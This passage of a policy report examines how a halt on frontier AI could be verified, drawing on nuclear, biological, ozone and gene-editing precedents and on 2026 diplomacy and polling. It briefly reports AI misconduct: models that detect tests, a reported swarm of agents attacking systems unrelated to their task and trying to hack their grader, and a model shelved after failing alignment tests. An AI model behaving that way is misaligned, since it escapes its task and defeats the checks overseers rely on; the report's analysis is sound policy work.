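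However, a spread-out project needs more chips in total, so a chip register is more likely to show that some are missing. It also needs more staff, any of whom might talk. Rahman rates both a register with location checks and rewards for whistleblowers as highly effective against private groups. Against a state, Rahman rates the register as medium and the rewards as low. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic in either case.

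### Watching researchers

Research is harder to monitor than training because many new methods take no more than eight H100s to develop, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* identifies no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. It lists 28 measures that might still help. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring organisations that declare themselves, five for checking how known chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

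Informants and ordinary intelligence work are the most useful ways to find secret projects, and they need no new technology. Rewards for informants could follow the model of an American programme for financial fraud, which offers them 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A regime could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers. Only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

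Inside known companies, AI systems could read the code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would see fewer trade secrets. But inspectors would need proof that the operator had submitted all of its code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the reviewing system. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvement. An unexpectedly high score would be a reason to investigate, but a normal score would be weak evidence of compliance, since some models can detect tests.

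Inspectors would review the code for every sizeable training run at a monitored site and look for methods that nobody knew when the ban began. A group that secretly discovered a better method could not use it on the largest clusters, which would be monitored, without exposing itself. It would be limited to hidden chips, so the value of this check depends on how few of those there are.

A government could use any of these measures to spy on critics or suppress legitimate science. The measures also require a clear definition of forbidden research, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* deliberately does not provide. A narrower definition allows less intrusive monitoring but leaves more progress unrestricted.

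The chance of finding banned research depends most on who is doing it. Human researchers can defect or be interviewed, and their colleagues can notice when they disappear. If AI systems do the research instead, a secret project may need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and few people would know enough to report it. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but it works only on chips that inspectors have already found.

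## What earlier attempts at technological restraint show

Inspections only help if governments act on what inspectors find, and the best evidence on whether they will comes from earlier attempts to restrain a technology. These attempts differ in what they limit. The nuclear treaty limits the spread of a weapon that some members keep. The biological treaty forbids possession, the ozone treaty phases out production and use, and laws on heritable gene editing forbid one use of a common laboratory tool. Scientists who oppose mirror life want to prevent an invention. A halt on stronger AI would also have to prevent an invention, but companies and armies already want stronger AI.

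| Case | Access | Substitution | Detection | Response | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Suppliers restrict fuel and equipment | Centrifuges made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide | Inspectors missed Iraq's programme but caught North Korea | Sanctions and air strikes, with mixed results | Nearly universal, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |
| Biological weapons | Microbes and equipment are common | Many routes to a weapon | A defector, after 14 years | No penalty | Nearly universal, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
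| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Trade ban with outsiders | New chemicals replaced the old ones | Air measurements, after about five years | China acted and emissions fell | Universal |
| Heritable gene editing | Tools are cheap | Embryo screening meets much of the same need | Public disclosure, after the births | Prison for the scientist | National laws, no treaty |
| Mirror life | Few laboratories have the skills | Unknown | Untested | Untested | Scientists' own commitments |

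### The plan to put atomic energy under one owner

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over most of the world's atomic energy work, including the materials and plants needed for a bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the plan's first drafters relied more on international ownership than on inspections, and left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto.

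Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the bomb and then discuss how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto. In December a UN commission approved Baruch's plan with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from taking effect.

Neither government was ready to give up much. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until controls were working, because they feared the Soviet army in Europe. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin would never have abandoned it. Soviet archives show that Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection in November 1946, but only within the Security Council system,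 where the Soviet Union had a veto. The first Soviet test came in 1949, just after American intelligence had predicted 1953 as the most likely date and 1950 as the earliest.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids the quarrel over the veto by giving the United States and China one each, and by letting individual states punish violators. It does not settle which side gives up more. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China could see a halt the same way if it began while American models were seven months ahead.

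### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, Kennedy (1963) warned in *The President's News Conference* that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them in the 1970s. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and was warning of a danger, not making a forecast. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a secret Pentagon study from a month earlier, which named eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973. Only China and Israel had done so by then. In January 2026, nine states had about 12,200 warheads between them, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

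Most of the states that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that started one and ten that acquired weapons, so a state that started a programme was more likely than not to succeed.

Asterisk attributes nuclear restraint to several kinds of pressure. The United States offered its allies protection if they went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. After India's test in 1974, supplier countries agreed on which nuclear exports required inspections. Sanctions and the threat of force gave countries more to lose by pursuing a weapons programme, and having nuclear weapons became less respectable. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was weak at first, and the stronger system around it took about three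 decades and several shocks to build.

One of those shocks came from Iraq, which belonged to the treaty, but inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq continued its nuclear programme in secret. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, and then destroyed it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections, responded with a protocol that gives inspectors more access, but states can choose whether to accept it.

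North Korea shows that inspectors can detect a violation and governments can still fail to stop it. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. Years of negotiation and a partial freeze followed. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, tested a bomb in 2006, and now has about 60 warheads despite UN sanctions. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but that has not stopped the programme. Other governments had 14 years between the discovery and the test, compared with at most 12 months in Gan's main example of a paused AI race.

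No state has built nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. But sustained non-development would require that nobody build them, inside the treaty or outside it, and India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have all built them since the NPT took effect in 1970. If the risk were constant, four failures in 56 years would imply about a 24% chance of a 20-year period without one. There have been none in the 20 years since 2006, so the risk may have fallen, but one such period is weak evidence for the 90% reliability used in the earlier example.

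### Limits on the leading powers

The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, so it is a poor precedent for an agreement that would require the leading AI developers to stop too. Treaties that limited the strongest powers' own forces are closer precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty capped the battleships of five powers from 1922. It ended in 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States left in 2002 on six months' notice. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 after 15 years.

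Finke found that the exit terms of these and similar agreements mainly cover how a dissatisfied member may leave. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time, and members would need to stay ahead of a non-party that was building one. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months, which gives the other members more time to respond to a departure but makes joining riskier for a state worried about non-parties.

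### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, was already expanding a secret programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

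In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit, but the visits ended within a few years and never included Russia's main military laboratories, and nobody penalised Russia for the programme.

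The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most discouraging case for a ban on AI research. This large state programme stayed hidden for 14 years, despite a fatal accident and the thousands of people who could have reported it. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could reassure the other, so each had reason to cheat for fear that the other would, as in the stag hunt.

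The rest of the world held back from biological weapons partly because they were of limited use. When President Nixon gave them up in 1969, the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs are slow and hard to control on a battlefield. Governments would give up much more by forgoing stronger AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and Al Ramiah and colleagues consider it and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the strongest precedents for enforceable rules on AI. The convention's members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. But Syria joined in 2013 and used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017, so inspections did not remove every weapon from a government determined to keep some.

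### Ozone: a breach visible in the air

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators, sprays and foam. Every UN member state has joined. The treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with non-members, the kind of penalty that Barrett and Dannenberg expect to work once enough states have joined. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help with the cost.

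Industry could also make other chemicals that did the same jobs, which helped this treaty by removing the reason to cheat. Under an AI agreement, most substitutes would instead help a violator build what is forbidden. The nearest equivalent to the replacement chemicals would be specialised AI that provided many of the benefits of stronger general systems.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues, most of them at American government laboratories, reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. They had measured the gas at remote stations around the world. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheap. In 2019 another team traced 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly to two provinces. Chinese authorities cracked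 down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

Even with CFC-11, detection took about five years. Unlike forbidden computing, CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists found the breach without entering a factory. The damage also depends on the total amount released, so a few years of cheating only delayed the ozone layer's recovery, whereas a single forbidden AI model would mean non-development had failed.

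### Restraint among scientists

By 2018 many countries had laws or guidelines against using edited human embryos to start a pregnancy, because the changes would pass to later generations. Laboratories could still edit cells and, in some countries, embryos that would never develop into children. In November 2018 a journalist found records of a Chinese trial, and the scientist running it, He Jiankui, announced that twin girls had been born from edited embryos. A third child from the trial was born in 2019.

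Chinese rules had prohibited implanting gene-edited embryos since 2003 but set no criminal penalty for it. A court quickly sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, but the gene-edited children had already been born. China made the procedure itself a crime in 2021.

Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans, and at least one knew of the pregnancy, but none made it public. Regimes that rely on colleagues to report violations could fail in the same way. The scientists had no clear place to report what they knew and no reward for doing so, which the proposed programmes for AI informants would change. A norm that holds while few people want a technology may also weaken once investors want it. Demand for embryo editing has returned, and in 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study it.

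Mirror life would be made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating it, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They thought such bacteria were at least ten years away, and argued that nobody should create them without strong evidence that they would be safe.

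Giving up mirror life requires little sacrifice, since no company depends on it and scientists can still work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. The effort to prevent mirror life has not been tested, because no group is known to be close to creating it. Scientists tried something similar with the atomic bomb. Before the war, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep work on nuclear fission secret. According to a study that Hatz reviews, his success was limited or ambiguous.

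### How often treaties achieve their aims

Individual cases can mislead, so researchers have also compared treaties statistically. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that Steven Hoffman and colleagues searched about 24,000 records for a review published in 2022. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, 82 of which gave enough detail to combine. According to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the review found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable effect on average.

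Outside trade and finance, enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only treaty design choice associated with better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference. North Korea and the Soviet biological programme fit this pattern, because the response to the discovery of a violation was too weak in both cases to deter the next violator.

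The review is a reason for caution about any new security treaty, but it does not show how likely a halt on AI would be to succeed. The combined studies cover 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers study those with usable data. A study may find no effect because its data are weak. The results also do not prove that penalties caused the better outcomes, because states may accept strict penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

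Studies of the NPT face the same difficulty. A state that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining, so members would look more restrained even if the treaty did nothing. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 such studies. Six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no link.

To reduce this problem, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. A hidden difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse this result. But governments hide their interest in the bomb, so CSIS thinks the causal question may be unanswerable.

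Even if the NPT caused the whole difference, an annual rate of 1.14% would be too high for a regime that a single violator can end. If 20 states could build forbidden AI and each independently had a 1.14% chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one tried would be about 20% a year. The regime would then depend on stopping nearly every attempt.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

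In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that AI is useful throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology's most important use is in weapons and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They also argue that AI has no input as easy to restrict as enriched uranium or plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved many to China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

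The supply of advanced AI chips is in some respects easier to control than the supply of nuclear material. More than a dozen countries mine uranium, while one company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips and another manufactures nearly all the leading designs. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this concentration is temporary, which matters most for a halt meant to last decades.

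A bigger difference is that the compute needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling. For decades, IAEA inspectors have treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. If that amount had fallen threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume for compute, a bomb would have needed seven millionths of a gram after 20 years.

The nuclear regime did face one large gain in efficiency. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium using about a fiftieth of the electricity the older method needs, and the plants are smaller and easier to hide. The engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from Europe to Pakistan, which used them to build a bomb. Khan then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls fiftyfold in less than four years.

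Violations of AI limits are also harder to define and detect than violations of nuclear limits. Seismic instruments can record a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away. Horowitz and Kahn point out that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees, so governments may disagree about whether anyone has crossed a line. Governments also lack an event like the bombing of Hiroshima to convince them of the danger. Asterisk is more hopeful that weak early rules can grow stronger after warnings, as the nuclear rules did over three decades, but there may not be that much time with AI.

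These differences make nuclear history a weaker basis for predicting how limits on AI would fare, but nuclear institutions can still be useful models. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for each article of their draft agreement to show that similar mechanisms are politically and practically feasible. Their reasons for believing the agreement would work are separate and often specific to AI. Hatz finds that scholars also use nuclear history to identify what would fail.

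### Technologies that nobody counts

People remember technologies that changed the world, so failures of restraint are easier to find than successes. If scientists drop an idea before anyone builds it, there may be no treaty, scandal or archive for a historian to study. Suppose people tried to hold back 40 technologies and succeeded with 30. If historians wrote about all ten failures but only ten of the successes, restraint would appear to have worked half the time instead of three-quarters.

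Bleek's list partly corrects for this by including the 21 states that considered nuclear weapons but never acquired them, such as Sweden, which had a serious programme. Human reproductive cloning may be another case of restraint. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, but many countries have banned the cloning of people, and nobody has confirmed a cloned human birth.

Hidden violations, by contrast, make restraint look more successful than it was. A historian writing in 1978 could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, and some agreements that look successful now may have undiscovered violators. Many abandoned technologies also offered little or had substitutes. A complete list might therefore make restraint look more common, but not much easier for a technology as valuable as AI.

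## Would states join and stay? Conduct, surveys and simulations

How governments and companies behave towards AI is more direct evidence on participation than earlier treaties, which dealt with other technologies. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show through choices that involve giving up something. Conduct is usually a better guide than statements, because a government that wants a joint limit can give the same speech as one that only wants its rival to slow down.

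### From a pause to a request for tools

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer stopped. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July, and the company later trained Grok 4 with more than 20 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. The letter called for a verifiable pause but didn't offer a way to verify one, so a company that stopped would have had to trust its competitors to stop too.

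Some developers also saw little benefit in stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to show the faults that researchers would have studied during it.

In July 2026, 1,171 staff at the leading companies signed a more modest request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks for American support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. The signatories do not ask anyone to use the tools yet. They say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the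 people who direct the research want the option of a coordinated slowdown.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A public list of names may give companies some of the confidence in one another that a stag hunt requires, but it does much less for governments. Signing also required little of the signatories, because they were asking someone else to act, and the list doesn't show how many of their colleagues declined.

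### A slower race

Amodei's essay, published on 12 September 2026, went further and called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

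Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the international terms Amodei has in mind, from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then require tests before a model's release, and finally set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

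Sustained non-development would require much more than pacing. Amodei, who made the most prominent appeal for restraint in 2026, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because AI's benefits are so large.

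Sam Altman of OpenAI called embedded evaluators a "great" idea and said OpenAI would adopt it without waiting for legislation. Musk replied that Amodei was right. Their agreement was striking given how fiercely the three compete, but each was endorsing a limit that would also apply to the other two. In the formal models, mutual restraint is attractive even to players who would cheat if they could.

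### Washington's argument and Beijing's

Neither government welcomed the proposal. On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) also reports his remark that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress.

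Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, argued that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they build but thought it important to stay ahead of China. After the November summit, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to break into computers (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If the main danger is a rival having the strongest AI, slowing down makes the country less safe, and a limit must be very reliable to be worth accepting.

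The White House chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

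Beijing objected that the plan would make an American lead permanent. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry read the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony". A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said all parties should jointly promote open and inclusive AI development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way.

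Chinese analysts developed the argument in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. One of them, Zhang Xiaorong, said the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for other firms. Another, Liu Dian, pointed out that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made a similar accusation, calling the proposal "regulatory capture", in which an industry obtains rules that protect it from competition.

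Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and questions whether the industry should police itself. A leader who was sincerely afraid of frontier AI and one who wanted to protect a market would both propose that everyone slow down together, so the proposal is weak evidence for either motive.

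In July, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He has also said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control. A state can endorse all of this without giving up any capability. Paul Triolo, an adviser on technology policy, told Forlini that the two governments had yet to agree even on which models to test and how, and that any agreement was "a long way" off.

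### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the agreement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Under a restriction regime, such a channel could help each side judge, before responding, whether a suspicious event is an accident or a breakout, but it would carry only what each government chooses to report.

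At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Nobody has said publicly what these are. Trump said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), which suggests that the guardrails have yet to be defined. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for coordination on AI risks but doesn't mention guardrails. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

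The most specific result is an agreement between the two leaders, reported by Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. A government could keep that promise with AI of any strength, so the agreement restricts one use of AI without limiting how capable the AI can be. Trump's call for cooperation on "super intelligence" does not necessarily refer to systems beyond human ability, because his administration now uses that term where others say "artificial intelligence".

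Past conduct gives little evidence that states would stay in an agreement. The trade truce that Trump and Xi extended earlier in the year runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). After a change of president, the United States also abandoned two of its own AI rules, the 2023 reporting threshold and the AI Diffusion Rule, which were both far less demanding than a halt. A regime lasting 20 years would have to survive at least four American presidential elections.

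On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

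Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. These appeals show that some governments would probably join an agreement if the two leading powers made one. They are much weaker evidence about the leading powers, which would have to give up the most.

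### What companies and governments did in the same months

Anthropic kept buying computing power. Global Times lists contracts worth more than $180 billion: $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Anthropic also pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. It was preparing to go public at a valuation of around $2 trillion.

This is mixed evidence about whether Anthropic means what it says, although the newspaper treats it as proof that the company does not. Much of a developer's compute serves customers, and a limit on training would leave that business in place. A company that expects everyone else to keep racing also has reason to buy chips while it argues for a slowdown. But long contracts make a later halt more expensive, because the company would owe the money whether or not it could train new models. Shareholders who paid for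 rapid growth would also have a financial reason to resist a halt.

Global Times also points to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra as a contradiction. That release came in early September, before Altman endorsed Amodei's plan, so it cannot show that OpenAI broke its word. OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence. On 16 September Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Qi quotes, predicted, "No company will actually slow down." Twelve days later, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests.

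OpenAI showed real restraint in giving up a product in the middle of a race, though only briefly, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. ABC News reported that the company had already delayed its public offering while it continued its safety work. These decisions show that a developer will hold back a model that fails its own tests. But a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a company would comply with an international limit by giving up a model that worked well.

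Anthropic has also acted on one promise, which Amodei made in September. By November it had outside evaluators working inside the company. Such openness is burdensome, and inspectors in a restriction regime would need something similar. But Anthropic chose its evaluators and can end the arrangement, whereas Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control concerns inspectors who answer to a rival state.

The American government's clearest action was to tighten its chip controls. The Commerce Department filed its rule on rented chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new limits to test the two countries' fragile détente. Bessent said that China, for its part, was trying to build its own chip supply, so Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200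 chips they could still buy with a licence.

### Denying chips to a country the agreement needs

In his essay, Amodei asks Washington to seek an agreement with China and also to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that this combines a request for cooperation with an open attempt to widen the American lead. The essay supports part of that reading, since Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

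The case for doing both is that if the United States is well ahead, it can slow down a little without falling behind and has longer to respond if China breaks an agreement. Amodei compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. The comparison suits the leader better than the follower, because two superpowers with capped arsenals could still destroy each other, but a trailing country that agrees to progress at the same speed as its rival stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts.

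Gan's payoffs allow a rough test of how much this matters. Two countries that share strategic control equally each get 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from a race, and a country that pauses while its rival secretly advances gets 0.6. Suppose the United States would notice a Chinese breakout at once, so that China's only alternative to pausing is a race. The table shows the results if China expects less than half of the control. The last column gives the lowest chance of American compliance at which China does better by pausing.

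| China's share of control under the agreement | China's share if both race | Mutual pause | Race | Trust China needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 21% |
| 30% | 50% | 1.78 | 1.0 | 34% |
| 30% | 30% | 1.78 | 0.52 | None |

In the second row, China thinks it would catch up in a race but that the agreement would freeze it in second place, so it needs considerably more trust before it will join. If its share under the agreement were only 15%, it would need to be more than 60% sure that the United States would comply. In the third row, China believes that the chip controls will hold it back in a race as well. Racing is then so unattractive that China would pause even if it expected the United States to cheat.

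The shares are invented, but the example shows where the two sides disagree. Denial makes China more likely to join if Beijing believes the controls will work, and less likely if it expects to overcome them. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". Chinese commentators look at the models instead. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A government that trusts that figure would see little reason to accept second place.

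The controls may also change China's trust in the United States, which is held constant in the table. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Forlini that Xi was unhappy with American moves to contain Chinese technology and saw AI as a "once-in-a-lifetime chance" to reshape the balance of power. China could easily read a new restriction that takes effect on the day of a summit as a sign that Washington would also use any agreement to contain Chinese technology.

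Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a government can end the denial by joining. China cannot end the present US controls this way, because the United States has not offered to lift them in return for a limit on AI. Amodei would keep the controls in place during negotiations, which would give up one of the few things the United States could trade.

It is uncertain how much that trade would achieve. If Chinese companies order few H200s even when they can get a licence, Beijing may care more about having its own supply than about access to American chips. Selling more chips would also give inspectors more to account for and, in Gan's model, leave other states less time to respond to a breakout. A promise of monitored computing inside an agreement would avoid most of these problems, but China would depend on hardware that its rival could switch off.

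### What the public thinks

Americans are more worried about AI than their government is. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, reports that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while only 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) finds more negative than positive views in each of the five surveys it compares.

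Support like this could help a president who wanted a treaty, since ratification would need votes from both parties. But a person can think AI is moving too fast and want only safety tests. The poll questions also mentioned no downsides to slowing down. Someone who says "too fast" might answer differently if told that China would continue, or that a new medicine would arrive ten years later. The official American argument rests on that trade-off, so these polls do not show that voters reject the argument.

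Opinion elsewhere seems more favourable to AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. But people who are excited about AI products can still support limits on the strongest systems, and regional averages are a poor guide to opinion in China. Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, so public opinion there would probably have less effect on whether the government joined or stayed in an agreement.

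### What players do in simulated races

In simulation games, people make the decisions that polls leave out. Teams in Intelligence Rising play governments and AI companies that invest in research, negotiate and react to one another's moves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Races were destabilising, and the theft of models and research made cybersecurity important in many games.

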